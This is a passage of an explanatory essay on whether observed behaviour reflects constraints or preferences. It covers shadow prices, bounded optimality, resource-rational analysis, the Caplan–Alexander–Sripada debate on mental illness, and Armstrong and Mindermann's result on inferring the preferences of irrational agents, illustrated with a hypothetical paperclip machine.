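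That argument works for the date-indexed machine, which approves of its schedule whenever it thinks about it, but it doesn't show that a machine whose preferences change would approve of the changes. On the 1st such a machine approves of wanting paperclips, and on the 2nd it approves of wanting them gone, but it doesn't have to approve of the alternation on either day. To accept the alternation, it would also need something such as concern for its later selves or what *If Anyone Builds It* calls "meta-utilities", which are preferences about how one's preferences should change.

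The machine might also have no interests that last beyond a single day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if someone is so fragmented over time that they have no lasting concerns, inconsistency between their choices may be inevitable. It focuses mainly on people like the would-be saver, whose wish for a decent retirement persists through every lapse and is set back by each one. A machine that wanted paperclips one day and their destruction the next might have no lasting wish that the alternation could frustrate. We could say that each day's self got in the way of the others, but no one would have had a plan for the whole month that failed.

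A machine might value the change for its own sake, wanting to want paperclips on odd days and to want them gone on even days. This would be a single lasting preference with dates in it, and the machine would protect its midnight switch as carefully as the date-indexed machine protects its shredder. To tell the two machines apart, the engineer could offer each one a permanent goal of making paperclips and have another robot do the shredding on even days. The date-indexed machine can accept if it cares only that the shredding happens, but a machine that values its own changes will refuse.

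## When a constraint and a preference produce the same choices

Offering a lock can distinguish machines that have behaved identically until then, because they would pay different amounts for it. Economists have a more general version of this idea, in which a limit on how much of something an agent can use can lead to exactly the same choice as a dislike of using it. We can calculate how strong the dislike must be for the choices to match, and which changes will make the two agents choose differently.

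Imagine two machines that decide how long to think before they act. The limited machine has nothing against thinking, but its processor allows only a certain amount per decision. The reluctant machine could think for as long as it liked, but it dislikes thinking and counts every unit of it as a loss. If V(x) is the value of a decision after x units of thinking, the machines solve these problems:

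- Limited: maximise V(x), with x no greater than B
- Reluctant: maximise V(x) − p × x

B is the limit, and p is the penalty that the reluctant machine assigns to each unit of thinking. If thinking has diminishing returns, both machines choose the same x when p equals the rate at which value would rise if the limit were relaxed slightly. This rate is called the limit's shadow price, or Lagrange multiplier.

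### A worked example

In this invented example, a decision made with x units of thinking has a value of 10√x, and the limited machine can use at most 4 units. It uses all 4 and gets a value of 20. At that point, more thinking would add value at a rate of 5/√4 = 2.5 per unit, so the shadow price of the limit is 2.5.

Now suppose the reluctant machine dislikes thinking enough to count each unit as a loss of 2.5 in value. It keeps thinking while more thinking adds value faster than that, and stops when 5/√x = 2.5, which is also at 4 units. An observer who sees both machines make this decision a thousand times will find no difference in their choices.

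If the stakes double, the two machines choose differently. When the value of a decision is 20√x, the limited machine still stops at 4 units because it has no more. The reluctant machine now stops when 10/√x = 2.5, which is at 16 units. They differ because the shadow price of the limit has risen to 5 per unit, while the reluctant machine's dislike is still 2.5 per unit.

We can also offer each machine the right to use a fifth unit at the original stakes. For the limited machine, this would raise the value of the decision from 20 to 10√5, or about 22.36, so it will pay up to about 2.36. The reluctant machine will pay nothing, because it can already use a fifth unit and chooses not to.

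| | Limited machine | Reluctant machine |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking at the original stakes | 4 units | 4 units |
| Thinking at double stakes | 4 units | 16 units |
| Most it would pay for the right to use a fifth unit, at the original stakes | about 2.36 | 0 |

### Which limits have a matching price

However much a machine dislikes thinking, some limit on thinking would lead to the same choice. Suppose a machine that dislikes thinking chooses to use 4 units of it. If fewer units had led to a better decision, the machine would have chosen fewer, because it would also have had to think less. So 4 units must also be the best choice for a machine that doesn't mind thinking but can't use more than 4 units.

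But not every limit has a matching penalty. Russell and Subramanian consider machines, such as automatic mail sorters, that have several procedures for making a decision, each with a running time and an expected quality. They prove that with a fixed deadline, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If each second instead reduces the value of the decision by a fixed amount c, the best program is the procedure with the highest quality − c × running time.

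One of their examples has procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline of 5 seconds selects the 5-second procedure. But quality rises by exactly 0.1 for each second, so a price of 0.1 per second makes all three procedures equally good. Any lower price selects the 7-second procedure and any higher price selects the 2-second one. Whether some price would select the 5-second procedure on its own depends on its quality:

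| Quality of the 5-second procedure | Prices per second that select it |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | some, for example 0.1 |
| 0.5 | none, though a price of 0.1 produces a three-way tie |
| 0.4 | none |

In the last row, the 5-second procedure beats the 2-second one only if the time penalty is below about 0.07, and beats the 7-second one only if the penalty is above 0.15. No penalty meets both conditions, so if a sorter keeps using a 5-second procedure of quality 0.4, an observer who knows all three qualities can rule out a steady dislike of spending time. A deadline would explain the choice. A more complicated dislike, such as an extreme aversion to going past 5 seconds, would also explain it, but that is just a deadline described as a preference.

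The limit must also affect the choice. If a machine may use 4 units of thinking but would use at most 3 even without the limit, relaxing the limit would not improve its result, so the shadow price is zero.

Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, describes a case where the conditions hold. An agent starts with certain probabilities of choosing each option, and thinking changes them. A quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and the agent's computing resources limit D to at most B. Naudé then replaces the limit with a cost, so that the agent maximises

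(1 − β) × expected utility − β × D

where β is between 0 and 1. Dividing by 1 − β shows that the agent is paying a price of β/(1 − β) for each unit of D.

An agent that seems to make random mistakes can be described with either a constraint or a preference. Suppose it starts out equally likely to take either of two actions, one of which is worth 1 more than the other, and let D be the KL divergence, in nats, of its choice probabilities from that even split. If the agent has a penalty of 1 per nat of D, it does best by taking the better action about 73% of the time. An agent with no penalty but a matching limit on D will do the same. We could therefore explain the same rate of mistakes by an unwillingness to process more information or by a limited ability to process it. If the better action is worth 2 more instead, the agent with the penalty will take it about 88% of the time, while the agent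 with the limit will stay at 73%.

### Two tests and their failures

These examples suggest two tests for telling a constraint from a preference. One is to raise the stakes and see whether the choice changes. The economist Bryan Caplan has applied a version of this test to mental illness, using threats instead of rewards. The other is to ask whether the agent would give something up to have the limit relaxed.

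The stakes test can make a constraint look like a preference if the limit covers many decisions together. Suppose a machine has 40 units of thinking a day and makes ten decisions, each worth 10√x if it gets x units. The machine gives each decision 4 units. If we double the stakes of one decision, the machine will give it about 12.3 units and cut the others to about 3.1. It doesn't dislike thinking, but it uses thinking sparingly on each decision because that leaves more for the rest. We can detect the daily limit by doubling the stakes of all ten decisions, because the machine will then go back to 4 units for each. At the original stakes, it would also give up about 2.5 in payoff for a forty-first unit.

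The test can also be wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose a machine finds thinking more unpleasant when more depends on the result, as an anxious person might. If doubling the stakes also doubles its dislike, from 2.5 to 5 per unit of thinking, it will still stop at 4 units and look like a machine with a limit.

The payment test depends on exactly what we offer. If we offer a unit of finished thinking, done by another machine, the reluctant machine will want it too, because it can then do 3 units itself instead of 4 and reach the same decision. That saves it 2.5, so it would pay slightly more than the limited machine, which values the extra unit at 2.36. To tell the two apart, we have to offer the capacity to think and leave the thinking to them. The test also works only if the machine has money or other resources to pay with, however much it wants the limit removed.

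A more serious problem is that a constraint may also keep an agent from noticing the constraint or asking for its removal. The paperclip machine with the bad scanner won't pay for a repair it sees no need for. A machine with a faulty relay might know about the fault and want it fixed, but if the relay also turns its "yes" into a "no", the engineer will hear it refuse. A limit on thinking can have the same effect, because working out what a fifth unit of thought is worth takes thought, and the machine may have used its four units on the decision itself.

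An agent's refusal of an offer is weaker evidence of what it wants than an acceptance. A machine that pays for a new relay has shown that it wants what the relay will bring, but if it refuses, it may be content without the relay, mistaken about what the relay does, or unable to accept. To find out which, the engineer could show it what the relay does, give it more time and provide another way to answer. But she has to guess the constraint before she knows which of these will help.

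### Simon and the search for something good enough

The economist Herbert Simon used limits on time, knowledge and computation to explain how people actually choose. In his theory of bounded rationality, as Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe it, people set an "aspiration level" and take the first option that reaches it instead of looking for the best one. Simon called this satisficing.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the example of someone choosing among seven gambles who wants to win at least $5. The second gamble pays between $5.50 and $9.75, so the person takes it without looking at the other five. If one of those would have paid $20, the person seems to have chosen badly. An observer who assumes the person is rational and has seen all seven gambles might conclude that the person doesn't care about winning more than about $5.

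The cost of looking offers a better explanation. Suppose the options are worth anything from 0 to 10, all values are equally likely, and each look costs c. If the best option so far is worth a, the next one will beat it with probability (10 − a)/10, and by (10 − a)/2 on average. The expected gain from another look is therefore

(10 − a)² ÷ 20

and it makes sense to stop when this is no more than c. If each look costs 0.8, the person should accept the first option worth at least 6. If each look costs 0.2, they should hold out for 8. Lieder and Griffiths cite work by Caplin and colleagues (2011), who proved that satisficing is the best strategy for certain problems where information is costly, provided the aspiration level adapts.

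To find out whether the person doesn't care how far above 6 an option is, we could show them the whole list so they don't have to search. Someone who stopped because searching was a burden will now choose the best option, while someone who only wants "good enough" might choose any option worth 6 or more. This test is like the offer of finished thinking, and it can't show why searching was a burden. The person may have had little time or found the search boring.

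### From the best action to the best program

If thinking uses up time or computation, an agent might try to take that into account in every decision. The mathematician I. J. Good called this type II rationality. Russell and Subramanian point out that choosing the best way to think about a decision may take more computation than the decision itself. In a timed chess game, for example, an agent could run out of time working out exactly how long to consider its first move.

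Their own standard, bounded optimality, avoids this problem because it compares whole programs instead of single thoughts or actions. Formally, the agent's program l must have the highest value of

V(l, M, E)

where M is the machine, E is the set of environments it might face, and V is the average utility of what happens when M runs l in those environments. The comparison includes only programs that M can run. No program on an ordinary personal computer can play perfect chess against grandmasters under tournament rules. But a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold only a finite number of programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected score. That program is bounded-optimal, even though it will sometimes make poor moves.

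Simon's satisficing agents have limits too, but Russell and Subramanian note that his work offered little guidance on how to design them. Researchers could calculate the best aspiration level for some problems, but they couldn't compare the performance of satisficing agents with that of agents built differently. Bounded optimality makes that comparison, since it covers every program the machine can run.

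Calling an agent bounded-optimal doesn't establish what it wants. In Russell and Subramanian's theory, the utility function is external to the agent and defines the designer's problem. The agent's program may represent that function, but it doesn't have to. Someone who calls the paperclip machine bounded-optimal must therefore specify a utility function first. Its program might be the best available for making paperclips on a very poor processor, or the best for making and shredding them on alternate days on a good processor.

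### Probability matching

Lieder and Griffiths apply bounded optimality to the human mind. They call their method resource-rational analysis. It looks for the mental shortcut, among those that a brain can use, with the highest value of

expected value of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used

Effort spent on one decision isn't available for later ones. A person with limited time and attention therefore has to weigh the benefit of each decision against the effort it uses, as the machine did under its daily limit of 40 units. Lieder and Griffiths believe that in most cases evolution, learning and development have already produced a good shortcut, which the person only has to use. They don't think people work out the formula in their heads.

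One habit that they explain in this way is probability matching. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two buttons. On each turn one of them pays, and it is the left button 70% of the time. Someone who always presses the left button will win 70% of the time. Instead, people usually press each button about as often as it pays. If they press the left button 70% of the time, they win only

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time

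Under the strange-preference description, these people like variety and will give up some winnings to have it. Lieder and Griffiths report a different explanation by Vul and colleagues (2014), in which people choose by running quick simulations in their minds. If someone imagines a single turn before each press, and the left button pays in 70% of the imagined turns, they will press the left button 70% of the time, which is probability matching.

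Someone who imagined three turns instead of one, and chose the button that won in most of them, would press the left button about 78% of the time and win about 61% of the time, up from 58%. But if imagining a turn takes one second and pressing a button takes three, imagining more turns lowers the rate of winning. Imagining one turn gives 0.58 wins every four seconds, or 0.145 a second, while imagining three gives 0.61 wins every six seconds, or 0.102 a second. The person who imagines only one turn therefore wins more in the same amount of time, despite making more mistakes.

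Vul and colleagues found that one simulation is best when an action takes at most three times as long as imagining it. If the action takes much longer, extra seconds of thought matter less. In the same example, if pressing a button took 100 seconds, three simulations would give slightly more wins per second than one. More simulations are also worthwhile if the prize grows and the person's time is worth no more than before. This fits experiments in which people gradually moved from probability matching towards always choosing the better option as researchers offered more money.

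The experiments with money are evidence against a fixed limit of one simulation, but they don't rule out a taste for variety. Someone who would give up a few cents for variety might not give up $50 for it, so they too would stop matching as the prize grew. Removing the need for simulations would separate the explanations better, for example by telling people which button pays more often and making sure they believe it. Anyone who was only saving time should then press that button every turn, while anyone who likes variety will still sometimes press the other.

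### Whether constraints can explain too much

Suppose a machine can run only one program. That program is bounded-optimal whatever it does, because there is no other program to compare it with. So a theorist who is free to choose the constraints can make any behaviour optimal, just as Shah could take any policy and construct a utility function that it maximises.

Several researchers raised versions of this objection in commentaries published with Lieder and Griffiths's article. Davis and Marcus wrote that the claim that people are bounded-optimal is meaningless when taken to the limit, because "whatever the brain does is constrained by whatever the architecture is". Bates, Sims and Jacobs complained that theorists assume different constraints for decisions, memory and language, and so risk inventing an explanation to fit each result. They proposed using the same kind of constraint everywhere,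 a limit on how much information a system can carry.

Lieder and Griffiths replied that there really are different kinds of constraint. A limit on information can describe how much a person remembers, but not how much computation they can do with it. Their main answer was that constraints are properties of the brain that researchers can measure separately from the behaviour they want to explain. Examples include how fast nerves carry signals, how many neurons the brain has the energy to keep active at once, and how many items a person can hold in memory. If researchers can't measure a constraint, they should estimate it from one set of results and test whether it predicts others.

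This makes the theory testable, because a measured constraint may not produce the behaviour. If a test shows that someone can hold seven items in memory, but they use a shortcut that would be best only for a person who can hold four, then the shortcut is not the best use of their memory. Lieder and Griffiths also describe studies in which people fell short of this standard. In simple visual judgements, people gathered more evidence before deciding than was best for earning rewards quickly. In a planning task, they achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between good decisions and time spent, and agreed with the optimal strategy about 55% of the time.

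Ma and Woodford noted in their commentary that some models give the brain a fixed amount of a resource, while others let it use more at an increasing penalty, and that these models make different predictions about what happens when the environment changes. Psychologists had usually assumed that working memory, which holds information for a few seconds, divides a fixed amount of resources among the items a person tries to remember. According to Lieder and Griffiths, van den Berg and Ma (2018) found that a model in which the total depends on the benefits and penalties of using more better explains how performance varies with the number of items. That is evidence for a penalty rather than a fixed limit, though the penalty may come from the energy that neurons use and needn't be anything the person dislikes.

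In practice, researchers often have to estimate constraints from behaviour. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge this and suggest that assuming bounded optimality can help, because it narrows the candidates to constraints that would make the observed behaviour optimal. This is a reasonable way to find candidates, but the same behaviour can't then be evidence that people are bounded-optimal, since the researchers assumed they were. To test that, they need an independent measurement or a new prediction.

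Davis and Marcus also gave examples they thought no sensible constraint could explain. People die taking selfies in dangerous places, and parachutists have forgotten to pull their ripcords. Ordinary people can remember far more after learning memory tricks, so their neurons can't have been the limit. Lieder and Griffiths answered that a good shortcut only has to work well on average, so single disasters don't refute it. They agreed that neural limits alone don't explain failures of memory, and suggested that our memories may be better suited to problems our ancestors faced, such as finding their way and dealing with other people, than to ten-digit numbers. The point about averages is sound, but the appeal to our ancestors gives theorists another assumption they can choose freely, unless they have separate evidence about which problems those ancestors faced.

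Some mistakes are hard to explain by limited resources. In another commentary, Mandelbaum and colleagues described a 1975 experiment in which people who believed that Jesus was the Son of God read a fake news report that archaeologists had found letters in which the New Testament's writers admitted that he was not. The believers who accepted the report then believed more strongly than before that Jesus was the Son of God. A shortage of time or memory might explain why people change their minds too little, but it doesn't obviously explain why they would change them in the wrong direction. A strong wish to keep the belief is a more natural explanation. But if those people also want to know the truth, that wish gets in their way much as a faulty scanner would.

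## The dispute over mental illness: strange wants or limited control

Writers on psychiatry have argued for decades about whether mental illness involves unusual wants or limited control, either of which can get in a person's way. The economist Bryan Caplan holds that people with most psychiatric diagnoses could act differently but prefer not to. His critics reply that something limits these people's control over what they do. The two sides largely agree about what the patients do and disagree mainly about how to describe it.

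### Economists who hold tastes fixed

Some economists avoid explaining behavior by unusual wants. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) wrote that tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They complained that economists usually stop investigating once the answer seems to be a difference in tastes, and proposed looking for differences in prices, incomes and skills instead. Like the essayist who wrote about the paperclip machine, they assumed that agents act rationally on their preferences. But the essayist would conclude that an odd agent wants odd things, while Stigler and Becker would conclude that it faces unusual prices or has unusual skills.

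They explained addiction this way. In their theory, people want heroin only for the euphoria it helps produce. The amount of euphoria also depends on a person's capacity for it, which past use wears down. Suppose one dose gives a new user 10 units of euphoria, but a year later it gives only 5. Each unit now takes twice as much heroin, which doubles its price, so the user settles for less euphoria, say 8 units. But 8 units take 1.6 doses, so he uses more heroin and gets less euphoria, although his tastes haven't changed. His heroin use grows only because his demand for euphoria is inelastic, meaning that he cuts back by less than half when the price doubles.

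Stigler and Becker explained habits by the effort of making decisions. Someone who always buys from the same shop may just be saving herself the trouble of comparing prices. Suppose a search costs C and finds a price p, and the price she pays then creeps up by a fraction δ with each purchase until she searches again. The best number of purchases between searches is roughly

√(2C ÷ δp)

If a search costs $2.50, the item costs $10 and δ is 2%, she should compare prices once every five purchases. An observer who saw only the other four might think she didn't care about money.

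Stigler and Becker accepted that nobody can prove directly that tastes are stable, and asked readers to judge the assumption by how much it explains. A theorist who chooses the constraints freely can make any behaviour optimal, so an economist could invent a worn-down capacity for euphoria just to save the assumption. But their account of heroin can be tested, because it predicts that higher prices should reduce addicts' use relatively little.

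### Caplan's case for strange preferences

Caplan (2006), in *The Economics of Szasz*, applied the same theory of consumer choice to mental illness and attributed the difference to people's preferences. He built on the work of the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz, who had argued for over forty years that mental illness is a myth. Szasz accepted that some people behave abnormally, but thought psychiatrists make a moral judgement when they diagnose them. He compared bodily illness to a broken television set and mental illness to a programme the viewer dislikes.

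In Caplan's version, a physical illness shrinks the range of things a person can do. Someone with flu can't walk as fast as usual, and someone with paralysed legs can't walk at all. Most mental illnesses leave this range unchanged and involve only unusual wants. An alcoholic, for example, has a very strong preference for alcohol over things like a career or a stable family. Caplan also remarked that nobody accuses a boy with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) of forgetting to play video games. In his view, a person with ADHD strongly dislikes work and has a strong taste for variety.

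He called such preferences extreme, meaning that few people share or approve of them and that they greatly affect a person's life. He still thought they were coherent, and that people with mental disorders usually have more definite and predictable rankings than the average person. A moderate Humean could therefore find nothing irrational in them.

Caplan also argued that brain research can't settle the dispute, because preferences have causes in the brain just as constraints do. Finding a chemical that correlated perfectly with a love of chocolate would reveal the biological basis of a preference, but it wouldn't show that chocolate lovers are unable to refuse chocolate. Scott Alexander, his main critic and the psychiatrist who described the blue-minimising robot, agrees with him about this.

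### The test by threats

For doubtful cases, Caplan proposed the "Gun-to-the-Head Test" to see whether incentives alone can change the behaviour. No threat will make a paralysed man walk, but if an alcoholic stops drinking when someone points a gun at him, Caplan concludes that he was able to stop all along and preferred not to. If the threat makes no difference, the alcoholic is very probably unable to stop, though Caplan didn't regard this as certain.

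Patients are rarely threatened with guns, so Caplan looked for evidence about milder incentives. He cited van Ours (1995) to support the claim that hard drug use is quite sensitive to price. He also cited Higgins and Petry (1999) on programmes that pay heavy users of alcohol and drugs to abstain, and reported that a high percentage of these users will stop completely for a moderate sum. Some psychiatric hospitals reward good behaviour with tokens that patients can exchange for snacks, magazines or permission to walk in the grounds. These schemes improve hygiene, reduce violence and can even reduce delusional talk.

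The evidence about prices seems to conflict with Stigler and Becker's prediction, but both could be right if addicts buy less when the price rises, but by a smaller percentage than the price increase. This evidence is weaker support for Caplan than it seems, because an addict who buys half as much heroin after its price doubles may have run out of money. That doesn't show he could have cut down while he still had some. The payments are better evidence because the users could still have bought the drug and chose the money.

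### Delusions as preferences

Delusions are harder to describe as preferences, since people don't ordinarily choose what to believe. Caplan argued that they sometimes do. Many religious believers adjust their other beliefs to the evidence but apply looser standards to doctrines that give their lives meaning. Someone who believes that the FBI is watching him may benefit similarly, because the belief implies that he is important.

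Caplan's main example was John Nash, a Nobel-winning mathematician diagnosed with paranoid schizophrenia. Nash said he had thought of himself as a godlike figure. He later compared his recovery to dieting, because he had used willpower to reject delusional ideas. While he was ill, he also renounced these ideas when he had been in hospital long enough and wanted to leave. Caplan reasoned that a man compelled to think himself godlike would have expected to free himself at any moment, so he would have had no motive to deceive his doctors.

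In *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness* (2015), Alexander replied that hiding a belief under threat shows only that a person can think strategically. He is certain that Greenland is in the northern hemisphere, but he would deny it to avoid a frightening electric shock treatment. This is a good reply to the evidence about what patients say. Nash's plans for leaving hospital suggest that his delusion didn't control all his reasoning, but they don't show that he could have dropped the delusion whenever he liked.

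Caplan conceded that genuine hallucinations are constraints, since no threat could make him see a blank wall where his computer is. Alexander added disordered speech, a symptom that patients can't hide. Some people with schizophrenia wander from topic to topic until they lose the point of a sentence, or choose words by their sound. Alexander had told such patients that he would be more likely to discharge them if they spoke coherently, and as far as he could tell, they couldn't. These were informal trials on his own patients, but by Caplan's test they suggest a constraint.

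### Where the line blurs

Alexander's main objection was that preferences and constraints are hard to tell apart in ordinary cases, such as trouble concentrating. He imagined Alice, who has ADHD and depression, and Bob, an executive with flu. Both miss work, can't concentrate, and spend their evenings in bed, though they would like to work long hours and be active afterwards. Caplan would say that Alice has unusual preferences and Bob has an illness, even though they behave alike while Bob is sick. Alexander concluded that Caplan was relying on assumptions about causes, and noted that even the causes might be similar. Bob's immune system is probably releasing chemicals that make him rest, and according to one theory of depression, Alice's immune system is doing the same by mistake.

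In *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness* (2020), Caplan answered that flu reduces both what people can do and what they want to do. When he was ill, he couldn't lift as much weight and also didn't feel like lifting. He accepted that some cases are unclear, but thought they were few and that his test could help with them. In his view, the two categories cover every possibility because anyone who does something either wanted to do it or had to.

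Alexander (2020), in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, replied that people mind flu because they feel too ill to do anything, not because they can lift less. He also pointed out that the test would classify many physical illnesses as preferences. When he had shingles, a viral infection that can cause severe itching, he scratched constantly, but he would have stopped at gunpoint. A person with a migraine would leave her dark room for a loud party if someone threatened to kill her. If Caplan answers that she can't stop feeling the pain, the same is true of an anxious person's anxiety.

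*Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness* (Alexander, 2023) gives examples in which a preference seems to turn gradually into a constraint. In one, Alexander can usually run 5 km before he has to stop. If a demon threatened to kill him, he might manage 6 km, then 7, and with a larger threat and a million dollars, 7.1. At 7.2 km he would collapse. Caplan's test implies that he merely preferred not to run the first 7.1 km and was unable to run the rest, even though the difficulty is the same kind throughout.

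The gradual change doesn't abolish the distinction, because Caplan can still say that no incentive would get Alexander to run beyond a certain distance. But the example shows that a constraint can make an action harder long before it makes it impossible. Stigler and Becker's theory can account for this, because an illness can make an action more burdensome without changing what a person wants. The woman with a migraine wants to avoid pain, as everyone does, but bright light hurts her more than it hurts other people, which is almost exactly how Alexander describes her. So an economist can explain why she lies in the dark, and why a threat would get her up, without assuming she has a strange preference for darkness.

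Critics also complained that no result could count against Caplan's view. Kevin Corcoran, writing for Econlib in 2023, quoted a footnote in which Caplan said that if incentives fail to change someone's behaviour, the behaviour may be involuntary but isn't necessarily so. In 2006 Caplan had said that such behaviour was highly likely to be involuntary. The 2006 version is the better test, because under it a failed incentive is evidence against him. Alexander's example is a psychotic man who keeps attacking the police after they threaten to shoot, because he thinks he is invincible. By the 2006 version the man probably has a constraint, though it may be a limit on his information, since he might well have stopped if he had believed that bullets could hurt him.

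### Goals, urges and their strengths

Alexander estimated that about 95% of people who see an outpatient psychiatrist choose to go, which is puzzling if their behavior already reflects what they prefer. Caplan explained this by arguing that people can have preferences about their preferences, so a depressed woman may prefer to stay in bed and also wish she didn't prefer it. Alexander suggested calling the preferences people endorse "goals" and those they would rather not have "urges". This resembles the earlier distinction between ideal-self and revealed preferences.

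He then gave them strengths. A mother's desire to attend her child's wedding has a strength of 100, but a migraine gives her an urge of 200 to stay in her room, so she misses it. If someone threatened to shoot her unless she went, her fear of death, with a strength of 9,999, would make her go. This doesn't show that she could have gone without the threat, because the threat added a much stronger motive.

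The same sums can also illustrate how treatment can help. An imagined alcoholic wants to stay sober for his family with a strength of 100, but his urge to drink has a strength of 200. A drug lowers the urge to 180. Joining Alcoholics Anonymous, seeing a therapist, the risk of losing his job, reading about self-control and staking $20,000 on his sobriety raise the total strength of his reasons to stay sober to 190, and he stops drinking. Then a friend dies, which adds 20 to the urge, and he leaves Alcoholics Anonymous, which subtracts 20 from his reasons to stay sober. The urge is now 200 against 170, so he starts drinking again.

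Caplan could accept all of this arithmetic, because even in Alexander's model the drinker always does what he is most strongly motivated to do. The model does explain why we should sympathise with him and help him.

### Sripada's model of limited control

Sripada (2022), in *Mental Disorders Involve Limits on Control, Not Extreme Preferences*, rejected the "Law of Desire", the assumption that people always act on their strongest desire. It implies that we can infer what people most want from what they intentionally do. On this assumption, someone who washes their hands for the thirteenth time in a row, although their skin is cracked and painful, must have wanted that thirteenth wash most.

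In Sripada's alternative, the regulatory control model, people have fairly stable goals and also spontaneous tendencies, which he calls pulses. A pulse may be an urge, a craving, a memory or a pull on the attention, and it leads to action unless the person blocks it. Psychologists study this blocking with simple tasks. In one, people see the word "red" in blue ink and have to name the ink colour, so they must suppress the tendency to read the word. In another, they press a button for every letter except X. Because X appears only about one time in ten, they develop a habit of pressing and have to stop themselves when it appears. People can also regulate stronger states. Smokers, for example, can reduce a craving by turning their attention away from a picture of cigarettes.

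According to Sripada, people act against their strongest desire when three conditions hold:

1. Their strongest overall desire is to do one thing, such as listen to a lecture.
2. They have spontaneous pulses to do something else, such as notice the ticking of a clock.
3. Their ability to regulate these pulses is limited in some way, so some of the pulses lead to action.

A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder may, dozens or hundreds of times a day, have thoughts about contamination and feel an urge to wash. Sripada thinks they could readily resist any one of these urges. Resisting them all is much harder, because the effort is unpleasant, goes on for hours, and uses mental capacities the person needs for planning and solving problems. The limit comes from the total burden, so testing whether the person can resist during a few minutes of threat doesn't measure it.

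ADHD involves a different limit. People with ADHD block most distractions, but they fail somewhat more often than others, and distractions are everywhere. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a student blocks each distraction with a probability of 0.99 and meets 200 a day. She will average two lapses a day, and her chance of a day without any is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. On a test with ten distractions, she would have about a 90% chance of blocking them all, even without a threat. A small error rate can therefore leave someone forgetful and disorganised although she passes nearly every short test.

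In depression, sadness changes what people notice, remember and expect. A depressed person could question a gloomy thought if given a strong reason, but people usually accept how things seem to them, and nobody can check every thought all day. Most people also lack the skill to stop such thoughts from returning, which is why cognitive behavioural therapy teaches it. In schizophrenia, ordinary events such as a stranger's smile can seem deeply significant, and the person is probably also less able than others to notice and correct the resulting strange beliefs. A threat might briefly change what the person thinks, but the same impressions will soon come back.

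Corcoran had pointed out that Caplan's argument depends on the premise that people can always do whatever they can do under threat of death. Sripada's account gives reasons to reject this premise. Caplan also complains that economists explain nearly all other behaviour by preferences but make an exception for severe mental illness. Sripada's model makes no such exception. In his model, everyone has pulses and a limited ability to regulate them, and people with mental disorders have more troublesome pulses, less ability to regulate them, or both.

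### Why patients seek treatment

Sripada thinks Caplan can't explain why someone with ADHD goes through months of demanding treatment. If she prefers variety to being organised, she already has what she wants. Caplan might say she is trying to avoid other people's disapproval. Sripada replies that we should then include the disapproval in her options. If she prefers being organised and on good terms with people to being distracted and in trouble, then by the Law of Desire she will be organised.

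Sripada argues that appealing to preferences about preferences doesn't help Caplan either. If the patient most wants distraction, it is unclear why she works so hard to get rid of it. If she most wants to be rid of it, something must be preventing her from getting what she wants.

One could keep the Law of Desire by supposing that patients' preferences change over time. The paperclip machine with changing preferences would pay for a lock on the days when it wanted paperclips, and a patient might likewise want to be organised when she books her treatment and want distraction the next morning. But Caplan rejects this kind of model for most mental illness. He thinks it doesn't fit the most serious cases, such as addicts who only want to be left alone with their drug. He also argues that if such conflicts were important, stickK, a website where people stake money on keeping their resolutions,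 would be a giant company. Without this model, he has no good explanation for the many patients who want to change.

### One urge or a whole day

Caplan has a better reply to Sripada's account of obsessive-compulsive disorder. If a woman washes her hands because resisting the urge feels unpleasant, she is acting on a preference to avoid that feeling, like the machine that could think for longer but dislikes thinking. Her dislike of effort needn't be unusual, though. Most people would dislike spending hours a day resisting urges, but they don't have hundreds of urges to resist.

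The limited mental capacity is a constraint in the stricter sense, and it applies to many choices together. Suppose the woman has 300 urges a day and can resist at most 50 of them. A threat would show that she can resist any particular urge, but she still has to give in at least 250 times a day. Caplan's claim that people either want to do something or have to do it is therefore incomplete until we know whether "something" means one wash or a day of washing.

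A fairer test would last as long as the problem does. Payments for staying off drugs can continue for weeks or months, so they are harder for Sripada to dismiss than a threat at gunpoint. They are still an imperfect measure of how users behave in ordinary life, because they add a clear and regular reason to resist.

Interpreting even a long test requires some knowledge of how the agent works. If an agent compares its desires and acts on the strongest, each wash shows what it most wanted, but if it has to block its urges one at a time, the same wash may be a lapse. Sripada cites reviews of the evidence that people work in the second way. He admits it is hard to define what such an agent "most wants", because its goals and its pulses motivate it separately and their strengths may not be comparable. Anyone who counts a strong enough urge as the agent's strongest desire can still use Caplan's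 description.

The paperclip machine could have either design. Its program might rank shredding above everything else on even days. Or it might start the shredder automatically hundreds of times on those days, while another part of the program, which pursues the goal of making paperclips, cancels as many starts as it can. An engineer who offered a large reward for cancelling the next start might get the same result from both machines. She could tell them apart by extending the offer to every start in the day, or by looking in the program for the part that does the cancelling.

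## Why behaviour alone cannot separate irrationality from strange preferences

An engineer who extends her offer to every start of the shredder learns more about what the paperclip machine does. Suppose she went on until she knew its whole policy, including how it would respond to every offer and threat. She could then predict everything it did, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that she still couldn't work out from the policy what the machine wants.

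They split the explanation of a policy into two parts. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1 and represents what the agent is after. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, with all the skill and all the errors the agent has. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy π if

p(R) = π

The engineer knows the machine's policy π and wants to find its reward function R. This is like knowing that two numbers add up to 10 and wanting to find the first one. It could be any number, because some second number always makes up the difference. Similarly, for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them. For π, one such planner ignores the reward function and always produces π.

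Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour, already knew about two milder ambiguities. First, doubling every reward changes neither the best policy nor the agent's ranking of its options, so this ambiguity is harmless. Second, two different goals can lead to the same actions in one environment, but an observer can often tell them apart by watching the agent in others. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann added is worse because watching an agent of unknown rationality in more environments may not remove it.

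### Three explanations of one week

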